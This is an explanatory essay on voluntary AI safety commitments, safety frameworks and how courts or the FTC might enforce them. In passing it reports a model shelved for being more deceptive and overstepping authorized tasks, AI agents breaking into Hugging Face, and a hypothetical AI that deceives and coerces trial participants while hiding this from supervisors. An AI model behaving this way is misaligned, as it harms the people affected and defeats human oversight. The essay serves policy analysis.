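# Lawfare on voluntary AI safety commitments and industry self-regulation

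## The promises and the questions Lawfare's writers ask about them

Since 2023, the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have publicly promised to test new models for severe risks, protect them from theft, publish the test results and, as a last resort, hold a model back. These promises are called voluntary commitments because no statute required them. They amount to self-regulation, since the companies write, apply and enforce the rules themselves. Lawyers and policy researchers, including some writing in the online publication Lawfare, have argued over whether such promises bind a company in any useful sense.

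Lawfare is a non-profit, non-partisan publication on law and national security. The Lawfare Institute publishes it, and Lawfare's editor in chief is Benjamin Wittes, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Current and former officials, journalists, practising lawyers and academics write for it alongside its editors and correspondents. Each article gives the opinion of the people who signed it, not a house view, so it helps to know who they are. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote two Lawfare articles from 2024 that bear directly on these promises, is head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford research non-profit, according to Lawfare's biography of him. Because he co-wrote both articles, their agreement on a point counts for less than agreement between two independent opinions.

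### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, President Joe Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to a common list of promises. The list, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight items.

Two of the promises concern safety. The companies would have insiders and outsiders "red-team" their models, which means attacking them to find flaws, with special attention to weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves, and bias. They would also share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. Two more concern security. The companies would protect the unreleased weights of their models (the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a model) and reward outsiders who report flaws. The last four, grouped under trust, are watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated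 sound and images, a public report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where an item mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier". The drafters gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so products already on the market were excluded. It is less clear which later models are covered, because "current" could mean July 2023 or the day of each release. The first reading covers every frontier model since then, while the second leaves out a model that only matches a rival's.

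Eight more companies signed in September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The text they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), sets a different threshold, covering models more powerful than the signing company's own best. That was probably the only way to make the promise meaningful for a firm that might never overtake GPT-4. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

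In both versions, the companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. Biden called the commitments real and concrete in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but his administration described them as only a first step towards binding obligations.

### The Seoul commitments

Ten months later, the British and South Korean governments obtained a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen companies. They include all seven of the first White House signatories, along with Cohere and IBM from the second round. The newcomers were xAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics and Naver of South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai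 of China. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

The signatories reaffirmed the eight White House practices almost item for item. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in full, also commits each company to publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework must set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how the company chose them, and describe how it will keep its models below them. If no mitigation can keep a model below the thresholds, the company promises not to develop or deploy it.

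By December 2025 twelve companies had published such frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. All twelve are among the twenty Seoul signatories, and the other eight signatories are not on METR's list.

### How a safety framework works

The main part of a framework is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a specified capability, specified safeguards will be in place or work will stop. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, goes through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

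The company starts by naming a tripwire, a capability that would make a model too dangerous to handle in the ordinary way. Karnofsky's tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction.

Next the company has to find out how close its model is to crossing the line. The ideal experiment would give determined novices some basic equipment and the model, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no access to the model. Nobody can run that experiment. A company could instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, though this is slow and expensive. Most testers in 2024 asked the model questions about chemistry and biology, which is much cheaper. Answering such questions is strictly easier than coaching a novice, so a model that fails them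 very probably cannot do the coaching, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous.

A model that looks weak in testing may do better with different prompts, further training or extra tools, so testers have to try hard to draw out its best performance. A prudent company acts when the tests suggest that the tripwire is near, without waiting for proof.

At that point the "then" half applies. The company may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get weapons advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. The company needs both safeguards because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. It can test the first safeguard by having a red team try to break it, and count it as sufficient only if the team fails. A company that cannot yet provide both safeguards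 does not deploy the model or even keep it, which in practice means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

Real frameworks follow this pattern loosely. In the versions that METR compared, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, measured against the tools available in 2021. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys such a model, and at a further "Critical" threshold it requires them during development too. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons. The 2021 baseline is useful because without it, each new model could pass as harmless on the ground that last year's models already gave as much help.

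### Three meanings of "binding"

In September 2026 six companies signed another White House pact, which Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The label "morally binding" is not much help, because "binding" combines three separate questions: whether the text states a definite duty, whether the company can rewrite it alone, and whether anyone outside the company can penalize it for a breach. A promise can do well on one of these and badly on the others. For example, a company might adopt a precise framework and drop it days later.

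Some of the White House commitments are more definite than others. Anyone can check whether a company published a report on a new model, but a company with almost any research budget could claim to "prioritize research." The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), noted that the companies had not agreed on a common set of tests or on how detailed their reports should be. The more serious gap, which Ee and O'Brien (2023) pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, is that nothing in the text connects the results of red-teaming to the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find that a model is dangerous and release it without breaking its commitment to testing.

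On paper, the Seoul text closes that gap with a deadline, a required document and a rule for stopping. But the company sets the threshold, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges whether the remaining risk falls below it. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), published in Lawfare four months before Seoul, Anderljung and the economist Anton Korinek accepted that companies were then trying to define unacceptable risk for themselves, but argued that governments, outside experts and the people affected would ultimately have to take part in the decision.

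The frameworks supply the missing details, some much better than others. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. xAI's document describes thresholds that the company "may" use. Karnofsky observed in his Carnegie Endowment primer that Google DeepMind's first framework left the company to choose safeguards case by case once a model reached a threshold. Even the firmer frameworks depend on words like "meaningful" and "sufficiently", which the company interprets. *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists' assessment of the early OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks, judged them worth encouraging but underspecified.

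The second question is who can rewrite the promise, and the more detailed the document, the more easily a company can do so. No single signatory can alter the White House list for the others, but the list has no terms on withdrawal, and only the verb "intend" ties a company to it over time. The Seoul text lets companies' approaches "evolve" so long as they give public reasons. This clause covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the fourth, which contains the promise not to develop or deploy. On a plain reading, a company could soften even that promise and stay within the text by giving its reasons publicly. All twelve frameworks provide for their own revision. OpenAI (2025) calls its framework "a living document", and Anthropic revised its own in 2026.

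A company can revise its safety framework without weakening its commitments. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, the second of the two Lawfare articles, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) worry that some companies will not keep their safety practices up to date as models improve. A framework that nobody could amend would guarantee that those practices fell behind. Anderljung and Korinek also expect good standards to change substantially as knowledge of the risks grows. But companies approve their own amendments under competitive pressure, so the right to revise is most dangerous when rivals are careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a contagion effect, in which one firm's irresponsible practices weaken other firms' incentives to act responsibly.

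The White House and Seoul texts are alike on the third question, since neither names a regulator, a court or a penalty. The Seoul signatories agree to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in checking their adherence, so a company could apparently comply by reporting that none do. The frameworks all have provisions on accountability, but the accountability METR describes is oversight of how the company carries out its policy, which falls short of a power to punish. Outsiders can still embarrass a company. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their public conduct, though it is hard to say how much a poor score harms a company.

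Any heavier penalty has to come from law outside the documents. In January 2024, Anderljung and Korinek thought the federal government had few suitable legal powers. If the Department of Commerce learned that a company was about to deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, they wrote, it was not clear what the government could do. The president had emergency powers, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against unfair business practices, and the Department of Energy had some authority over capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction, but Congress had designed none of these for the purpose. Their example concerns a dangerous release, however, and a broken promise would be different grounds for a lawsuit. A law-firm memorandum, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), argued within days of the White House announcement that the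 FTC could enforce the commitments. States have since begun to legislate, starting with California's SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

### Three positions

One position is to rely on the companies' own commitments. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes the September 2026 pact as in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard, but acknowledges that it leaves questions unanswered. People who take this view can accept weak answers on revision and outside enforcement because they value rules that keep pace with the technology.

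A second position is to enforce the promises through existing law. Van der Merwe and colleagues look to tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when they are harmed, and point out that courts generally treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. They call tort law's role important but subsidiary, and would probably choose regulation over tort law if forced to pick one.

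The third position is to replace the promises with statutory duties. Anderljung and Korinek welcome self-regulation as a first step but consider it very unlikely to provide sufficient protection. They want a federal body that can turn standards into binding rules, punish violations and license the deployment of the riskiest models. Outside Lawfare, Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the new pact leaves companies free to define their own oversight. The advocacy group ARI, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, argues that government must set mandatory standards because developers have backslid on their commitments over the past year.

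## The case for self-regulation and the companies' record

Supporters' main argument for self-regulation is speed. When the White House announced the first promises in July 2023, Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar argued in the Center for Data Innovation's *Starting with private sector commitments will help the US strike the right balance on managing AI risks* (2023) that companies and governments can write and refine voluntary commitments much faster than legislators can pass laws. The dates so far support this. Seven companies made their promises eight months after ChatGPT appeared. California's SB 53 took effect two and a half years after those promises, and Duball reported that Congress was still at an impasse in September 2026. The newest pledge took about two months. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that companies including Anthropic,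 OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles" after King Charles III invited AI developers and others to a meeting in Scotland. Their promises include a "human-centred approach" to AI. Such general wording is easier to agree on than a rule about when to stop.

Promises are also easier to change than laws. Anderljung and Korinek's Lawfare article has an example of why that matters, although they use it to argue for regulation. GPT-3 had been widely available to researchers for nine months before anyone discovered how much better it did when told to think step by step. A law that fixed a model's tests on its release day would have missed the improvement, whereas a company can rewrite its tests within a week. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar point about Congress in September 2026, when he told reporters, in Duball's account, that advances in the technology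 and an "elusive" consensus had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete. But outdated proposals are weak evidence against a law that lets an agency update its own rules, which is the kind of law Anderljung and Korinek want.

Another argument for self-regulation is that companies can try out practices that legislators later adopt. Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, as METR recounts, and California later made them compulsory for large developers. Without the voluntary versions, legislators would have had to design the frameworks themselves.

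Many people who welcomed the early promises wanted something else to follow. Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, conceded that it was easy to call them too weak, too vague and too late. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said in its *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that they were a valuable first step but had to lead to binding rules. Anderljung and Korinek took much the same view. These views support letting companies go first, but give much less support to leaving them in charge afterwards.

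The argument for letting AI companies regulate themselves is that outsiders do not understand the models well enough to do it. President Donald Trump made this argument in September 2026, when he told reporters that it was very hard for someone from outside to "get into these models". Anderljung and Korinek agree that the industry has far more technical expertise than any regulator, but they see this as a reason to put the burden of proof on companies. If a regulator had to prove that a model was unsafe before blocking it, the regulator would usually lose. They therefore suggest that for the riskiest systems a company might have to make a "safety case", an argument backed by evidence that the system does not pose unacceptable risks. The regulator would probe the evidence and decide what risk is acceptable, much as regulators do in aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power.

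### What competition does to a careful company

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue in Lawfare that it is unwise to rely entirely on self-regulation, though they do not claim that self-regulation is useless. They worry partly about careless companies, which may take weak precautions or none. Their contagion argument is more troubling because it also applies to careful companies.

Suppose two companies are close to finishing equally dangerous models, and one delays its release by three months to build better safeguards. That company alone loses customers and investors because of the delay. If its rival is reckless and releases on time, the public still faces most of the danger. The careful company has then lost a great deal for a small reduction in risk, and its managers will find it harder to justify another delay.

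Anderljung and Korinek give another reason to expect the pressure to grow. They wrote in January 2024 that training a frontier model would soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that companies would have strong incentives to recover the money by deploying widely, even without adequate safeguards. More competitors would make the problem worse.

At the time this was a prediction based on incentives, but companies have since written the same logic into their frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. From October 2024, Anthropic's framework also noted that the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent measures. These clauses are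 arguably more honest than a promise that no company would keep under pressure, but they also mean that the least careful developer can affect how much protection the others have committed to provide.

### What the 2025 scores measure

The most systematic check on the White House promises is the 2025 study by Wang, Huang and colleagues. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen signatories using only what the companies had disclosed publicly. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged a little over half.

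A score of zero does not show that a company broke its promise. A company that protects its model weights very well but publishes nothing about it gets the same score as one that leaves them on an open server. Companies can have good reason not to publish, since a detailed account of their defences would help a thief. Some signatories may also have committed to little, because parts of the text apply only to models above a threshold. But the need for secrecy does not justify all silence, since a company can disclose that an independent firm checked its security without describing its defences.

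A high score for disclosure can reveal little about how a company will respond when its own staff raise concerns, as OpenAI's case shows. According to Duball, The New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. These events came after the study, so they do not show that the 83.3% was wrong when Wang and colleagues calculated it. The scores are best read as a measure of how much outsiders can check, and by that measure 53% is a poor result, because a promise with no regulator behind it depends on outsiders being able to check it.

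### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Disclosure matters less if a company can withdraw the promise itself. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained probably the best-known promise to stop. In the original version of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if their abilities outran its capacity to put the required safeguards in place. The third version, published in February 2026, dropped that promise.

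The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review in some circumstances. Time magazine reported that Anthropic also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

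Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company would not help anyone by stopping model training while its competitors were "blazing ahead". In the policy itself, Anthropic argues more fully that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic had also hoped in 2023 that its example would encourage governments to act, but by 2026 it saw little progress at the federal level.

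This is close to what van der Merwe and colleagues had described in Lawfare two years earlier. They saw the effect of competition on careful companies as a reason for legal regulation. With no such federal law likely soon, Anthropic responded to that effect by promising less.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time that the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models' abilities. He liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually and no single moment would cause alarm. The old rule at least gave employees and outsiders a threshold they could cite. The new condition for delay depends on how Anthropic's own leaders judge the company's lead and the size of the risk, and an outsider would struggle to contest either judgment.

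Whether Anthropic was right depends partly on how close its rivals are. If a competitor can release an equally capable model within weeks, pausing alone delays that capability by only weeks. But the old promise was also meant to give rivals and governments a reason to believe that Anthropic would make real sacrifices for safety. A promise to pause is evidence of that only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business. Anthropic's policy allowed for its own revision, so changing it broke no rule, which is the weakness of this form of self-regulation. The change is also the clearest evidence so far for the contagion argument, because Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason.

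### Two delays in late 2026

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorized. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

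As far as the companies' explanations show, no statute required either delay, and both presumably cost money. The delays are evidence for self-regulation and against any argument that competition always prevents companies from holding back. Anthropic's delay in training is especially awkward for its critics because it came nine months after the company withdrew its promise to pause, so the company evidently didn't need the promise to show restraint.

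Both delays were short, though. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Six weeks of security work may be worth more than a postponement of that length, but the estimate fits Kaplan's view that a company acting alone cannot slow the field much. The public record is also selective, because people hear about the models that companies hold back but rarely about those they released despite doubts. And each company decided for itself how long to wait, so nobody outside could have required a longer delay.

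### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

In principle, a joint promise is a better answer to competition than a lone one, because no company loses by taking precautions that every serious rival also takes. On 29 September 2026, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) lists SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX had acquired earlier that year.

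The document is one page long and has four points:

- Companies will adopt robust internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- Staff responsible for oversight will have enough authority to make sure that models do not hack into systems or gain access that nobody intended.
- Independent outsiders will audit the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board will review internal reports on how the controls are working.

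These points are mostly about who monitors the models. The Seoul commitments had already gone further by including thresholds and a rule for stopping, and Duball's account of the new pact mentions neither. The audits are the main advance, because outside checks were optional under the Seoul text. But The News International noted that draft state and federal legislation already included internal controls and outside audits, so the companies were hardly ahead of legislators.

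Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). The comparison is odd because courts normally enforce a constitution, and Duball reported that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism for the agreement. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC, which polices misleading claims by companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

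Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the pact as a start and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. He has a point, and so does Londono in welcoming a step towards a common standard. Six companies that compete fiercely, or supply one another, now have the same short list of duties, and if one fails to hire an auditor when its rivals have hired theirs, the failure will be easy to spot. But if the pact is supposed to lead to federal legislation, Trump's continued opposition is a serious obstacle.

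Critics object that when a shared promise carries no penalty, a company that quietly does less still gains on the others. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only robust liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord could work, but only with binding enforcement or federal oversight. No Chinese developer signed the accord, so some competitors would remain outside it even if every signatory complied fully.

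It is also hard to say how voluntary the companies' conduct now is. Two weeks after the signing, Adam Conner described a separate federal scheme as a "de facto" licensing system for AI models in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026). He pointed out that the administration had not released the framework behind it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If the government can in practice hold up a release, some apparent self-restraint may be a response to official pressure, and nobody can tell the two apart while the framework is secret.

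The pact became somewhat more definite on 3 December. According to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), the leaders of the administration's AI task force and of the companies agreed that day to set deadlines for its four goals, including the end of the month for hiring outside auditors. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites the White House and gives 31 January 2027 as the date for minimum oversight standards. If both dates are right, the companies will choose their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards.

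## Enforcing the promises through courts and consumer protection law

Of existing laws, tort law and consumer protection law come closest to penalizing a broken safety promise, but neither makes breaking one an offence in itself. A tort plaintiff must prove an injury, and a consumer protection agency must show that a statement was misleading.

### Gap-filler or centerpiece

American law already requires everyone, including AI developers, to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Van der Merwe and colleagues start from this duty in their May 2024 Lawfare article. The threat of damages gives a company a financial reason to take precautions before anything goes wrong. Nobody knew in 2024 whether or when Congress would create an adequate regulator, so van der Merwe and colleagues concluded that courts could fill part of the gap in the meantime. They would keep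 tort law even after regulation arrives, because courts can judge each case on its facts without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and because companies would find one agency easier to influence than the courts of fifty states.

They doubt that tort law would be enough on its own. A victim has to trace the injury to the developer, but someone whose bank password was stolen may never learn that the thief used AI. Election interference rarely causes the kind of injury or property damage that courts compensate. Lawsuits can take years and most end in settlements, so courts would set few precedents while the technology changed quickly. Liability also deters overconfident companies least. A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe expects to pay nothing, so it is more eager to release the model than a developer with a realistic view of the danger.

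Gabriel Weil, who teaches torts at Touro Law (Lawfare contributor page, *Gabriel Weil*), replied in Lawfare that August with *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He argues that developers profit from more capable models while strangers bear much of the risk. Economists call this a negative externality, and their textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it. A tax suits carbon emissions because economists can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. With AI, Weil expects the risk from a particular decision in a lab to be very hard to price in advance, but he expects that investigators will often be able to trace harm to a particular system and its developer. He therefore considers liability a better tool than a tax.

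Weil's next premise is that agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies do and are best at requiring precautions that already exist. Nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. A company that expects to pay for any harm it causes has a reason to look for new precautions, which it would lack if it only had to follow the rules.

This argument depends on strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could discourage useful work, because developers do not collect all the benefits of what they build. Weil answers that governments can subsidize those benefits without letting developers impose risks on strangers. Existing law already applies strict liability to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous.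 Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that this law offers a ready-made framework for advanced AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought a court could conceivably agree, but warned that judges are reluctant to classify more activities as abnormally dangerous.

Under negligence law, a company's voluntary commitments can help show that it was careless. They lose most of their legal importance under strict liability, because the company pays whether or not it kept them.

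### Harms too large for any company to pay

Both sides agree that ordinary damages cannot deter the worst outcomes. A company can lose no more than it owns, so a catastrophe that costs a trillion dollars is no worse for its shareholders than an accident just large enough to bankrupt it. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider such liability unfair, according to Van der Merwe and colleagues, who conclude that regulation has to cover these cases.

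Weil would instead charge companies for the risk of catastrophe when something smaller goes wrong. If an AI system causes modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that did not happen. Weil illustrates this with an imaginary AI system that runs a clinical trial. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. The drug then makes the participants ill. His invented figures work out as follows:

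- 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million.
- The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion.
- Dividing the $2 billion among the 100 participants gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages.

The punitive award is 200 times the compensation. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, although it has also let courts consider harm that nearly happened. Weil acknowledges that judges dislike high multiples and that the law normally requires malice or recklessness, which few plaintiffs in AI cases could prove. State courts or legislatures could drop the malice or recklessness requirement, but they have less freedom to allow high multiples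 because states cannot override a constitutional limit.

The award also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the jury had chosen 0.02%, the punitive damages would have been $200 million, and at 2% they would have been $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators need a similar estimate to decide how strict to be, and must make it before any failure shows how the system misbehaves. That is fair, but a regulator can require a safeguard without putting an exact number on the risk and can correct the rule later.

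Another problem is that the company pays the $2 billion only if the smaller accident happens. If the chance of that accident were one in ten, the company would expect to pay only $200 million for imposing a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be ten times larger to make up the difference. Weil concedes that his remedy works badly if small accidents are unlikely to come before large ones. He also suggests requiring developers to carry insurance in proportion to their models' dangerous capabilities, so that they would start paying as soon as they deployed. Van der Merwe and colleagues like the idea of insurance but doubt that insurers could price such uncertain risks.

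Weil also accepts that competition limits what tort law can do. In his example, Meta releases a model's weights, Chinese developers learn from them and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that causes harm. No court would plausibly hold Meta liable. Tort law can make a company pay for its own carelessness, but not for the competitive pressure it puts on others, the problem Anthropic cited when it withdrew its promise to pause.

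The two sides are closer than Weil's title suggests. He wants legislatures to write the new liability rules because he agrees that judges may develop them too slowly. In a later Just Security article, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), he still finds existing law inadequate. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties were pushing at the end of September 2026 to impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced models. Unless such a law passes, an injured person has to rely mainly on the law that van der Merwe and colleagues describe, so their account is the better guide to how enforceable the promises are in court today.

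### How a promise becomes evidence of negligence

A plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and by doing so caused damage of a kind the law compensates.

As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not it has promised anything. A promise can create an extra duty if someone relies on it and drops their own precautions as a result, but few members of the public rely on a safety framework this way. Promises matter mainly in deciding whether the company breached its duty, because "reasonable care" is vague and a jury needs something to compare the company's conduct with.

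Industry practice is one such comparison. If most developers test their models for hacking ability before release and one does not, a jury may well infer that this developer was careless. But industry practice does not settle the matter, partly because an entire industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losses in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the trade did not supply them. A company can also depart from common practice for a good reason and persuade the jury that it acted reasonably.

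A company's own policy can be evidence that it knew about a danger and thought a particular safeguard was practical, which makes it harder to argue later that nobody could have foreseen or prevented the harm. Courts often admit internal rules for this purpose, but they generally do not treat breaking them as negligence in itself, since a company may choose to be more careful than the law requires. Some courts exclude such rules altogether, partly to avoid punishing companies for setting themselves high standards.

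Letting plaintiffs use a company's promises against it gives the company's lawyers a reason to advise it to promise less. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a related danger, that companies will avoid investigating or documenting risks because the records might help a plaintiff. But negligence law limits how much a company gains by staying silent. A company that promises nothing still owes the duty of care, and a jury can still compare it with competitors that do more. Silence helps much more if the whole industry falls silent, because common practice then weakens too. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is therefore a legal concern as well as a practical one, since it removed an example that a plaintiff could have cited against other developers.

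Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, treat the records as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks. Each change would weaken the incentive to stay quiet and would require a new law.

### When the FTC can act on a broken promise

The FTC can act before anyone gets hurt. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the agency looks for a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that is "material", meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

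The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy promises. In 2011 it charged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowed others to see it. Facebook settled and accepted an order governing its future conduct. It paid a $5 billion penalty only in 2019, after the FTC accused it of violating that order. A first case over an AI company's safety promise would probably also lead to an order, with a heavy fine only if the company then broke it.

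The 2023 law-firm memorandum that called the White House commitments more than "just voluntary" was referring to the FTC's power to act against deception. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have brought a case over a frontier safety commitment. Part of the reason is that the agency must show that a statement was misleading, which is hard to do with a promise as loose as the one to "prioritize" research. A claim such as "We test every new model for hacking ability before release" would be much easier to prove false.

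The audience for a promise also matters. The companies made the Seoul commitments to governments, and few customers read a safety framework before subscribing to a chatbot. A company could therefore argue that its rules for protecting model weights never affected anyone's decision to buy. That defence is weaker if the company repeats the promise in its advertising, or sells to banks and hospitals that ask about security before signing a contract.

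Companies' right to revise their commitments may be the biggest obstacle. A company misleads people if it quietly drops a safeguard that its website still promises. But if it announces the change before releasing the model, its statement is true at release, and the FTC has little basis for a deception claim. Deception law can therefore stop a company from lying about its precautions, but it does very little to stop the company from openly weakening them. The objection that enforcement encourages companies to promise less is also stronger here than in negligence law, because a company that says nothing about safety has made no claim that could mislead.

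### One broken promise under three kinds of law

A hypothetical case shows how much it matters which law a claim relies on. A developer states in its safety framework, and again on the web page where it sells to businesses, that it screens every request to its best model for attempts at hacking. A rival is about to overtake it, so the developer releases a new model with the screening switched off and leaves both statements unchanged. A criminal uses the new model to write software that wrecks the pumps of a water company that has never bought anything from the developer.

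Contract law offers the water company almost no remedy, because the company has no contract with the developer. One of the developer's customers might have a stronger claim if its contract includes the promise to screen requests. But standard terms often exclude statements made outside the contract and cap damages, and the customer would have to show a loss of its own.

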